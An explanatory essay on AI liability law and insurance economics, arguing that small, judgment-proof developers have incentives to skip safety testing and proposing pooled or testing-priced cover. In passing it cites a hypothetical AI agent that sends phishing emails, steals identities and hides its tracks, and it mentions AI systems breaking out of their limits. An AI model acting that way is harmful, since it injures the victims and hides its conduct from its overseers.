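# Pooling liability risk so that small AI developers can afford to test for serious flaws

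## How a flaw in an AI model becomes a debt for its developer

A company that develops an AI model can owe damages to people the model harms. A large company can usually pay, but a small one may go bankrupt, and it may also lack the money to fix a dangerous fault that it finds before anyone gets hurt. Liability pooling is one way to deal with such losses. Many companies contribute to a common fund, which pays when one of them has a loss it could not afford alone. Owners of nuclear reactors already have a similar arrangement.

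Suppose a company of thirty people licenses a general-purpose language model from a larger firm, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on pharmacy records, and sells it to pharmacy chains as an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The company has $4 million in assets. Some of its engineers worry that the assistant recommends dangerous doses to people with failing kidneys. They could find out by simulating a few thousand conversations with such patients.

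Suppose that nobody runs them and that the engineers were right to worry. Twenty patients take too much of a drug and suffer lasting injuries. Before the company has to pay anything, someone must notice that the injuries have a common source, which can be hard with AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a person who may never learn that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank login. Here the pharmacies have kept the chat logs, so the patients' lawyers make the connection and sue. They must show that the company owed the patients a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injuries, and what the injuries cost. Most viable claims of this kind settle before judgment, and the rest can take years. Suppose this one ends in an award of $1.5 million for each patient, or $30 million in all. The company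 hands over what remains of the $4 million after its legal fees and files for bankruptcy. The patients collect at most 13 cents on the dollar. The shareholders lose the company, but the law limits their loss to what they invested.

This company is a small developer, meaning one that trains or adapts AI models and whose assets are far smaller than the harm a serious flaw could cause. A serious flaw is a fault in a model that could cause enough harm to bankrupt its developer if victims sued and won. Both terms compare the harm with the developer's assets, so the sums can be modest. The dosing fault would barely affect Google's finances. Lawmakers' thresholds for dangerous AI tend to be much higher. A federal bill that Anthropic proposed in 2026 would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks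 in if 50 deaths*. Liability for 1/250 of that dollar amount would be enough to bankrupt the pharmacy company.

### Grounds on which victims can sue

In the United States the patients would rely mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which injured people claim compensation. Its most general rule is negligence, under which people must pay for harm only if they caused it by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the best main rule for companies that build general-purpose models, partly because it lets courts weigh a technology's benefits to outsiders. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness, so the pharmacy company would have a weak defense if other makers of medical assistants test whether their products are safe for kidney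 patients and it did not.

The court's inquiry is narrow, though. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, compares it with a case in which an SUV runs over a pedestrian. The court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip justified driving such a heavy vehicle. By the same logic, a court would examine which tests the company ran, but probably not whether anyone should have sold medical advice from this model at all.

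Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and rarely add to it. Product liability, the separate law on defective goods, mixes strict rules with rules closer to negligence in the US, and the mixture varies from state to state. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a "product"; in 2024 the most common answer was no, unless the software came inside a physical object. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish, generally only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as continuing to sell something the seller knows is dangerous. A bad test result in a company's files can therefore make a judgment larger, which is one reason the company might prefer not to have the result.

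The firm that built the base model, the company that fine-tuned it, and the pharmacies that offered it to patients all contributed to the injuries. It is unclear how a US court would divide liability among them. Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that there are few precedents on who pays for the acts of an AI agent or on how careful its developer has to be. Liability is even less clear when a user deliberately uses a model to commit a crime. Some courts will hold that the developer could have foreseen the crime and should have built in safeguards, while others will refuse to hear the claim, much as states have split over suing gun makers.

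Victims may also go uncompensated. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides its tracks, which the user could not have known. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that it failed to take, and there may not have been one. Under Senate Bill 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, the model's developer would pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort in a human and neither the user nor the firm that fine-tuned the model intended it or could have foreseen it. This would favour a small company that adapts somebody else's model, but only if the misconduct was unforeseeable, which the company could hardly claim once its own engineers had raised concerns about kidney patients.

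### The law in December 2026

The US administration has chosen to rely on liability instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He has also ruled out making taxpayers pay. When AI companies warned of catastrophe and asked for protection from lawsuits, he replied that the government would not be their "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Any proposal to back AI developers with federal money has to overcome that position.

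On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It did not specify the penalty, and it is not obvious which statute supports the demand. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires companies to report cases in which an AI system breaks out of its limits. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define such incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

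The White House also has a nonbinding accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relayed. A company of thirty people is not a party to any of this. It mostly faces the prospect of a lawsuit, in which its own records would be evidence. In October three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance asking developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse the root causes of incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident.

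Congress may make the rules stricter. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help outsiders sue AI developers, who would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

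The European Union already has such a rule for products. Its revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The patients would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect injured them, but they would not have to prove carelessness. They could claim for death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. A customer who only lost money could not use the directive, a gap that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses for firms that sell AI agents under their own brand.

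Under its provisions on evidence, once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with safeguards for trade secrets. That evidence includes any record of simulated conversations that went badly. If the company withholds the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A maker escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But a few thousand simulated conversations would have revealed this one, so skipping them does not give the company this defence.

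The European Union directive goes further than American law in dividing the blame. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product and then sells it counts as the manufacturer. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, a victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them, and that firm may then try to recover the others' shares. If the firm that adapted a base model is bankrupt, the base model's maker could have to pay the whole sum. A firm that modified a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its changes did not affect. This defence suits a machine with separate parts, but it is hard to see how anyone would apply it to a neural network, where further training can alter behaviour well outside the subject of the new data. No contract can limit what a company owes to victims. The one concession to small software firms is that a business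 customer that builds their software into its own product can waive in advance its right to recover from them any compensation it pays for a fault in the software.

Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, who is about to release a first app, thinks the new liability matters more to small software businesses than the EU's AI Act does. The European Commission proposed and then withdrew a companion AI Liability Directive that might have filled some of the gaps. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one member of the European Parliament who wants a new attempt, but the parliament's centrist parties disagree about it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s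 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### How insurance spreads a loss

Companies usually deal with such debts by buying liability insurance, which pays victims' claims against the insured company. For example, 100 companies might each have a 1% chance per year of owing $10 million. Each policy has a deductible of $500,000, the part of a loss that the company pays itself, and a limit of $10 million, the most that the insurer will pay. The insurer's average cost per company is 1% of $9.5 million, or $95,000 a year, and it charges a premium of $120,000 to cover its expenses and profit as well. If the pharmacy company held this policy, and the policy did not exclude AI, the insurer would pay only its $10 million limit toward the $30 million judgment. The company would owe the other $20 million and go bankrupt anyway.

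The insurer collects $12 million a year and expects one claim. If the losses are independent, meaning that one company's loss doesn't change the odds of another's, it will still face two or more claims in about 26 years out of 100, and two claims cost $19 million. It can prepare for those years by holding capital or by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. For a fee, another firm would cover, for example, the part of a year's losses above $20 million. Insuring more companies also reduces the risk. With 10,000 such companies, the insurer expects 100 claims, the actual number is usually close to that, and claims exceed premiums in fewer than one year in a hundred.

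All of this depends on the companies' losses being independent. Suppose the 100 companies have all adapted the same base model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a hidden fault in it comes to light everywhere at once. The average annual cost is still $95,000 per company, but in the year the fault appears, the bill is $950 million, against $12 million in premiums. Signing up more users of that model only makes the bill bigger. Losses that strike many insured firms at once because they share a cause are called correlated losses.

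Two further problems arise because the insurer cannot see how careful or risky each company is. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss, and the deductible exists partly to restrain it. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest companies to buy cover and the safest to stay out when the insurer cannot tell them apart. If half the 100 companies have a 0.5% chance of loss and the other half 1.5%, cover is worth $47,500 a year to a safe company, which may well refuse to pay a premium of $120,000. Once the safe half has left, the insurer's average cost rises to $142,500 per company, and the insurer has to raise the premium.

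Other arrangements sometimes cover risks that ordinary insurers will not take on these terms. A pool is an agreement among firms or insurers to share one another's losses by a set formula. A mutual is an insurer owned by the firms it insures. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one for the frontier AI companies. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers or an industry pool can bear.

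The EU directive similarly says that when a liable firm is insolvent, member states may compensate its victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would compensate the twenty patients after the bankruptcy, but it would not help the company when an engineer proposes the simulated conversations. If those conversations reveal a serious flaw, the company will have to retrain the assistant and refund the pharmacies, which would cost perhaps $5 million, and it has $4 million. Who should pay these costs so that the company is willing to run the test?

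## Why a small developer can gain by not testing

In the simplest economic model of liability, the threat of lawsuits gives a company enough reason to test, so nobody has to help it pay. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes a firm that can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. The best outcome for society is the lowest total of spending on care and expected harm, which is the size of the harm times its probability. Under strict liability the firm pays both costs, so it tries to minimize the same total. Under negligence, the firm's cheapest option is to meet the courts' standard of care, provided that the courts set it at the level that is best for society.

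The firm in this model knows how dangerous its activity is. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) considers a firm that does not know but can pay to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014) summarizes the result. Strict liability leads such a firm to gather as much information as society would want and then to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether courts look only at the firm's precautions or also at whether it should have investigated. Kaplow and Shavell (1992) argued that negligence can even make firms investigate too much, because a firm that meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether.

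Suppose an AI developer's model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cause $100 million of harm. A test that is certain to find the flaw costs $0.2 million, and repairing the flaw costs $12 million. Without the test, the expected harm is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. With the test, the developer spends $0.2 million, plus another $12 million one time in ten, which comes to $1.4 million on average. So society is better off with the test. A developer that always had to pay for the harm would compare the same two sums and run the test.

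That developer pays for all the harm it causes, and its chance of having to pay is the same whether or not it has tested. A small AI developer differs in both respects.

### Looking for a fault makes the firm easier to catch

The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that beer spilled during production was causing harmful and illegal emissions of ethanol. The company disclosed this, and the state's Department of Public Health and Environment then sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would never have known about without the company's review.

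*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of firms that have to search for their own violations. Such searches can be large. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas facilities alone. A firm has to search before it can correct its violations, but searching creates documents that regulators and opposing lawyers may obtain.

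In the model, a firm causes some harm *h*, but it does not know how large the harm is or how to stop it. It can investigate at a cost *i* and learn both. It can then either pay *c* to remove the harm completely or leave the problem alone. A regulator discovers an unfixed problem with probability *p* if the firm has investigated, and with a lower probability *q* if it has not, because there is no report to find and no employee who has read one.

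Once a firm has investigated, society wants it to fix every problem that costs less to fix than the harm it does. The benefit of investigating is the saving on those problems, *h* − *c*. Society therefore wants the firm to investigate if

*i* < the expected value of (*h* − *c*), counting only problems where *c* < *h*.

The regulator influences the firm through a fine, *F*. To persuade a firm that has investigated to fix the right problems, the regulator has to set the fine so that the firm expects to pay *h* for leaving a problem alone, which means that *pF* = *h*. But a firm that has not investigated then expects a fine of only *qF*, which is less than *h*. It will investigate only if

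*i* < the expected value of (*qF* − *c*), counting only problems where *c* < *h*, minus the expected value of (*p* − *q*)*F*, counting only problems where *c* > *h*.

The firm's threshold is lower than society's, so it investigates too little. This is partly because of the amount after the minus sign, which covers problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they cause. The firm won't fix these problems even if it finds them, so in these cases investigating only raises its chance of a fine. The fine is a cost to the firm but not to society as a whole, because the money goes to the government.

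The rest of the explanation is that when the firm finds and fixes a problem worth fixing, society avoids the whole harm, *h*, but the firm avoids only the fine it would have expected if it had stayed ignorant, *qF*. Public debate about environmental audits had dealt only with the higher chance of a fine. As Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, a negligence rule would remove that worry, since firms would owe nothing for problems not worth fixing. But it would not make firms value the benefits of investigating as highly as society does.

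The same reasoning applies to the AI developer. Suppose, for illustration, that its victims have a 30% chance of making it pay if it never tested, and a 90% chance if it tested, found the flaw and left it in. If the developer can pay at most $100 million, it now expects to lose 10% × 30% × $100 million, or $3 million, by not testing. It still prefers to test for $1.4 million, but by a much smaller margin than society would.

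If the repair cost $40 million instead of $12 million, this developer would stop testing. Society would still want the test, because it would cut the average cost from $10 million to $4.2 million. If the developer learned of the flaw, it would make the repair, because otherwise it would face a 90% chance of owing $100 million. But it would rather not learn of the flaw, since not knowing costs it only $3 million.

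### Charging more to firms that did not look

Pfaff and Sanchirico's remedy is higher penalties for firms that did not investigate. In the AI example, a developer that had tested and left the flaw in would have a 90% chance of paying about $111 million, and one that had never tested would have a 30% chance of paying about $333 million. Each would expect to pay $100 million, which equals the harm the flaw does, so testing would no longer make the developer worse off.

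A regulator usually cannot see how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three indirect signs. One is how the regulator found the violation. Suppose it catches 30% of the firms that investigated and 15% of those that did not, and that a revealing document plays a part in 70% of the cases in the first group and 20% in the second. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there is none, every firm expects to pay exactly the harm it does. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its sums come out right only with one and a third.)

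The regulator could instead offer a lower fine to firms that report their own violations, since a firm has to investigate before it has anything to report. But firms may report minor violations in the hope that nobody looks for major ones. The regulator could also add a penalty for any harm that the firm would have chosen to fix if it had known about it. This penalty, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call "inverse negligence", punishes a firm for its ignorance, whereas punitive damages tend to punish a firm for what it knew.

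All these schemes work only if the firm can pay. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume for simplicity that no upper limit on fines constrains the regulator. For a small developer there is always a limit, because nobody can collect more than the developer owns.

### When the damages exceed what the firm owns

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of liability does not fully deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. This person can lose only $30,000, the same as if the accident did $30,000 of harm. Firms in this position may take too little care. They may also enter businesses they should stay out of, as when an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

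Now suppose the AI developer has only $20 million. If it doesn't test, it can lose at most that $20 million, and its expected loss is 10% × 30% × $20 million, or $0.6 million. If it tests and finds the flaw, it can spend $12 million on the repair or take a 90% chance of losing $20 million. The repair is cheaper, so testing costs it $1.4 million on average, the same as it costs any other developer. That is more than the $0.6 million it expects to lose without testing, so it does not test.

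| | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with $20 million | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |
| Developer able to pay $100 million | $3.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Society | $10.0 million | $1.4 million |

These calculations leave out legal fees, lost customers and insurance, which can change the answer in either direction. They also assume that the developer cares only about its average costs. Real founders may be more cautious, because they would lose their jobs and years of work if the company went bankrupt, or because they don't want to hurt anyone.

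In the example, no increase in penalties would persuade the small developer to test. Raising the damages from $100 million to $333 million makes no difference to a company that has only $20 million. The developer would test if the chance of having to pay when untested rose from 30% to more than 70%, or if somebody else paid more than $8 million of the $12 million repair.

With the same chances and costs, any developer with less than about $47 million prefers not to test, so the problem is not limited to tiny companies. Yet any developer with more than about $13 million would repair the flaw if it found it, because the expected loss from a 90% chance of losing everything would exceed the cost of the repair. Developers between those two figures would therefore repair a flaw they knew about, but they have no incentive to look for one.

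A poorer company may also lack a reason to repair the flaw. The pharmacy company has only $4 million, so it could not pay for a $5 million repair. Suppose the dosing fault exists and the company has the same chances of having to pay, 30% if it doesn't know about the fault and 90% if it does. If it doesn't know, it expects to lose $1.2 million. If it knows, it can shut down and lose all $4 million, or keep selling and expect to lose $3.6 million. A company that cared only about money would keep selling. The test would then triple its expected loss without making any patient safer, so the company would refuse the test even if it were free.

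Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing damages it cannot pay may also "gamble for resurrection" by taking on further risky business in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the developer loses little more than it would have lost anyway.

### Whether a negligence rule would help

Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a firm that takes more care is less likely to have to pay, but it is still liable for any harm it causes, and the less it owns, the less care it takes. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. That reward is much larger, so some firms will meet the standard even though their assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. But a firm whose assets fall below a certain level will still ignore the standard and risk being held liable.

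Ramakrishnan's case for a negligence rule relies partly on this result and includes an example in which a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program because its expected cost is $60 million ($10 million plus 1% of the developer's $5 billion), compared with $75 million for the advanced program.

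Under negligence, if courts would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes nothing more. Keeping the basic program would leave it an expected $60 million worse off, so it upgrades. The comprehensive program, which is the best one for society, costs $200 million. If courts insisted on that one, the developer would do better to keep the basic program and lose every lawsuit. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program, but the incentive is too weak on these numbers.

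A negligence rule makes even less difference to the developer with $20 million. Repairing the flaw removes the danger completely, so a developer that tests and repairs owes nothing under either rule. This developer declines to test because $1.4 million is more than it expects to lose by remaining ignorant, even assuming that a court will blame it for not testing.

### How test records help the people who sue

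Victims can prove their case more easily if the developer has tested. Ramakrishnan writes that a company that investigates its product's risks creates "attack surface" for plaintiffs' lawyers, because its records may show both that the product can cause the injury and that the company knew. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can demand a company's internal documents, and the pharmacy company's test logs would contain the assistant's dangerous advice word for word and the date the engineers read it.

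Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive not to test. People who sue over a chemical have to show that it can cause their disease, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do the research that would prove it. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive may be stronger for AI developers. Regulators can order the makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products to test or to disclose hazards, but AI developers have no comparable regulator.

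If a developer has not tested, its victims have more to prove. They must show both that it should have tested and that testing would have prevented their injuries. Weil argues that the second will often be difficult, because nobody can trace how an AI model produced a particular answer. Ramakrishnan is less worried, since courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would have defeated a whole class of deserving claims. In a 1998 case, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

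Ramakrishnan wants courts to go further and let a jury infer carelessness whenever a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Victims would not need an expert to say what the developer did wrong. This would narrow the gap between tested and untested models by making it easier to win against developers that had not tested. It could move the 30% in the example toward 70%, although victims who never connect their injuries with a model would still not sue.

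Even under strict liability, a developer would have reason to fear its test records, because victims would still have to prove causation and test results could help them do it. Evidence of culpable conduct could also lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer worried about evidence of causation might release its model for anyone to download, because proving that a criminal had used that model would then be harder than if the developer ran it on its own servers and kept logs. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a court may find this riskier kind of release careless.

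The size of the award matters less to a small developer than to a large one. A company with $20 million that already faces a $100 million judgment loses nothing more if the jury adds punitive damages. The risk a test record poses to such a company is a higher chance of losing the case.

### Reasons to test anyway

Failing to test can be negligent, even if nobody else in the industry tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats did without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The same reasoning would count against a developer that declined to spend $0.2 million on a test when $100 million of harm was at stake. The paper also argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework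 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can carry legal weight because they help courts decide what is reasonable.

Testing is already at issue in lawsuits over chatbots. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. According to the complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release its GPT-4o model a day before Google released a competitor. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found that every AI developer answering a complaint about this kind of dangerous behavior claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

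These arguments make a strong case for testing at a company that can pay damages and afford to act on what it finds. A clean result is evidence of care, and so is a record of a flaw that the company found and repaired. If the company finds a flaw and leaves it in, the record is evidence against the company. OpenAI can pay for a repair, so a flaw it finds need not become evidence against it. The pharmacy company cannot pay for one, so testing helps it legally only if the test finds nothing.

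Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. Part of their evidence comes from nuclear energy, where research by Decker and Rauhut with judges, attorneys and insurers supported the view that a well-documented safety program can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and loans easier to get. This is evidence about what experts expect in an industry where regulators inspect the plants, so we can infer little from it about a company of thirty people that nobody inspects.

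Customers may be a more effective source of pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Buyers like these have good reason to ask for test results. Trout and colleagues also urge insurers to run or require performance evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

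In the example, testing costs the small developer $0.8 million more than not testing. The developer would still run the test if the results brought in more than $0.8 million of extra profit from customers who insist on seeing them, and a single large contract could be enough. But customers can only ask for tests they have thought of. A pharmacy chain might ask how often the assistant answers common questions correctly, and the developer could supply excellent figures without ever simulating a patient with failing kidneys.

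### Evidence about what AI developers do

There seems to be no direct evidence that an AI developer has avoided a test because it feared liability. The argument that developers do this is based on their incentives and on comparison with other industries. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that AI companies don't act only out of narrow self-interest, but sees no reason to assume that they are much more selfless than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

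The evidence from pollution also has limits. Coors's case shows that a company can suffer for reviewing its own pollution, but because Coors did carry out the review, the case isn't evidence that companies avoid such reviews. Pfaff and Sanchirico support the claim that other companies hold back mostly by quoting commentators on environmental law, who say firms fear that an audit could become a "prosecutorial road map". Firms that wanted legal protection for their audits had a reason to make that argument, though it may still have been true.

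The allegations against OpenAI do not fill the gap. They describe a company that cut its testing short to beat a competitor, not to avoid learning about flaws, and OpenAI says its testing was thorough. It is also one of the largest AI developers, whereas the incentive to stay ignorant should be strongest in little-known companies.

Direct evidence would be hard to find even if the practice were common. A skipped test produces no results, and a company has little reason to record that it skipped one on legal advice. Its conversations with its lawyers are usually confidential. The most likely evidence is a message in which an engineer proposes a test and a manager rejects it, but that message might become public only if someone later sued the company.

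## What liability insurance does to the reason to test

A developer with $20 million can lose only $20 million, so it would rather not look for a flaw that could do $100 million of harm. Liability insurance can put more money at stake. If a law required the developer to carry $100 million of cover, an insurer would have to pay for all the harm and would charge the developer accordingly. But insurance also shifts the loss from the developer to the insurer. Unless the price of the policy depends on whether the developer tests, the developer may have even less reason to test than it would without insurance.

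People with liability insurance often pay none of a claim themselves. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research finding that doctors rarely pay malpractice victims out of their own pockets, and that victims usually recover no more than the limit of the doctor's policy. They also cite research that found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of companies had to pay with their own money.

### How insurance can make ignorance attractive

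Bajtelsmit and Thistle model a firm that doesn't know how much harm an accident with its product would do, but can find out for free. Knowing would help the firm decide how much to spend on care, but would also expose it to classification risk, the risk that learning about its own hazard moves it into a costlier class, for instance one with a higher premium. The firm is risk-averse, so it would give up some money on average to avoid an uncertain cost, and it owns enough to pay for any accident. Its insurer can see how careful it is and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay.

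Suppose a product is equally likely to be mild or dangerous. An accident does $2 million of harm if the product is mild and $14 million if it is dangerous. Basic care costs $0.1 million and leaves a 10% chance of an accident, and extra care costs $0.4 million and leaves a 5% chance. Under strict liability, a fully insured firm pays for its care and its premium:

| | Total cost with basic care | Total cost with extra care |
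|---|---|---|
| Firm knows the product is mild | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Firm knows the product is dangerous | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Firm does not know | $0.9 million | $0.8 million |

A firm that doesn't know how dangerous its product is takes extra care and pays $0.8 million. A firm that finds out will pay either $0.3 million or $1.1 million, which is $0.7 million on average, because it stops paying for extra care when the product is mild. But finding out replaces a certain payment with an uncertain one. If the firm would give up more than $0.1 million to avoid that uncertainty, it is better off not knowing.

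This cannot happen to an uninsured firm under strict liability. That firm faces an uncertain loss whether or not it investigates, so knowing more can only help it. Insurance lets a firm replace all its uncertainty with a fixed premium, but only if it buys the policy before it learns more.

A difference of $0.4 million in either direction is a small risk for a firm that can pay $14 million in damages, and few such firms would pay $0.1 million to avoid it. Classification risk should deter firms mainly when bad news would cost them a large part of what they own. That is unlikely for the firm in the model, which has ample assets, but likely for a small AI developer.

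In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, society does not always lose when a firm stays ignorant. Under strict liability, the firm refuses information only when the gamble of learning it costs the firm more than better precautions would save. Victims receive full compensation either way. This assumes that money can make up for the injury, which patients with lasting injuries may dispute, and that someone has the money to pay them.

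The results under negligence depend on what courts expect a firm to know. If courts hold a firm that did not investigate liable for any harm it causes, investigating is worth more to the firm than it is under strict liability, because a firm that investigates and takes due care owes nothing. Even so, a large enough classification risk can make ignorance the better choice. If courts ask only whether the firm took sensible care given what it actually knew, it can meet the standard while staying ignorant, even without insurance. Knowing never hurts the firm if courts expect it to act on information only when that information was worth obtaining.

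### A policy that pays for acting on bad news

Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe an insurance policy that removes classification risk under strict liability. Every firm that investigates pays the same premium. A firm that then learns its product is dangerous and takes extra care receives a rebate equal to the cost of the extra care.

In the example, the premium would be $0.6 million, of which $0.45 million pays for expected claims and $0.15 million for rebates. A firm with a mild product pays the premium and $0.1 million for basic care. A firm with a dangerous product pays the premium and $0.4 million for extra care, and gets a $0.3 million rebate. Both pay a total of $0.7 million. A firm that doesn't know which kind of product it has pays $0.8 million, so every firm gains by finding out.

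The rebate insures the firm against the cost of acting on what it learns. The equivalent for an AI developer would be discovery cover. Unlike liability cover, which pays only victims' claims, discovery cover pays for fixing or withdrawing a model after the developer's own tests find a serious flaw.

Such a policy works only if firms commit to it before they investigate. Otherwise, a firm that learned its product was mild would leave, because another insurer could profitably cover it for as little as $0.2 million. The remaining firms would mostly have dangerous products, and their premiums would not pay for the rebates.

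### Whether the insurer can see who has tested

In the model, the insurer knows which firms have investigated. If it did not, a firm with bad news could keep quiet and buy the policy meant for firms that had never looked. A firm with good news could pay a lower premium by accepting a large deductible, which would deter any firm that expected an accident. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found in earlier work that a firm gains from knowing its risk when the insurer can't tell whether it has investigated. That work concerned how likely an accident is and assumed that courts hold every firm to the same standard of care.

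The later article, which concerns how much harm an accident does, lists hidden information among the complications likely to make this knowledge less valuable, but does not analyze that case. So it is unclear whether secrecy would encourage testing. Secrecy could also encourage the wrong kind of testing, in which a developer tests to decide how much insurance to buy and then leaves the flaw unfixed.

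### The $20 million developer with compulsory insurance

Suppose the law makes the developer from the earlier example carry $100 million of liability cover. If the developer has not tested, there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw and a 30% chance that the flaw's victims can make the developer pay, so the insurer expects claims of 10% × 30% × $100 million, or $3.0 million. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the insurer adds nothing for expenses or profit.

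If every developer pays this price, a test costs a developer $0.2 million and saves it nothing. Repairing a flaw would not save it money either, because the insurer would now bear the loss from a flaw left in place. A developer that cared only about money would therefore not spend $12 million on a repair.

If the premium instead depends on testing, a developer that hasn't tested still pays about $3.0 million, but one that has tested and repaired any flaw it found pays close to nothing for this risk. Testing and repairing cost $1.4 million on average, so the developer saves about $1.6 million by doing both.

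| Developer with $20 million | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |
| $100 million of cover at a flat price | $3.0 million | $4.4 million |
| $100 million of cover, priced on testing | $3.0 million | $1.4 million |

The insurance has to be compulsory, or customers have to insist on it. Otherwise the developer would stay uninsured and expect to lose $0.6 million, because most of the $3.0 million pays for harm that an uninsured developer would leave its victims to bear.

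The policy also has to be large enough to make testing worthwhile. With $25 million of cover, a developer that didn't test would pay a premium of $0.75 million and still have a 3% chance of losing its own $20 million, because the judgment would exceed the limit. Its total expected cost would be $1.35 million, slightly less than the cost of testing and repairing. With $50 million of cover, the expected cost would be $2.1 million, and the developer would test.

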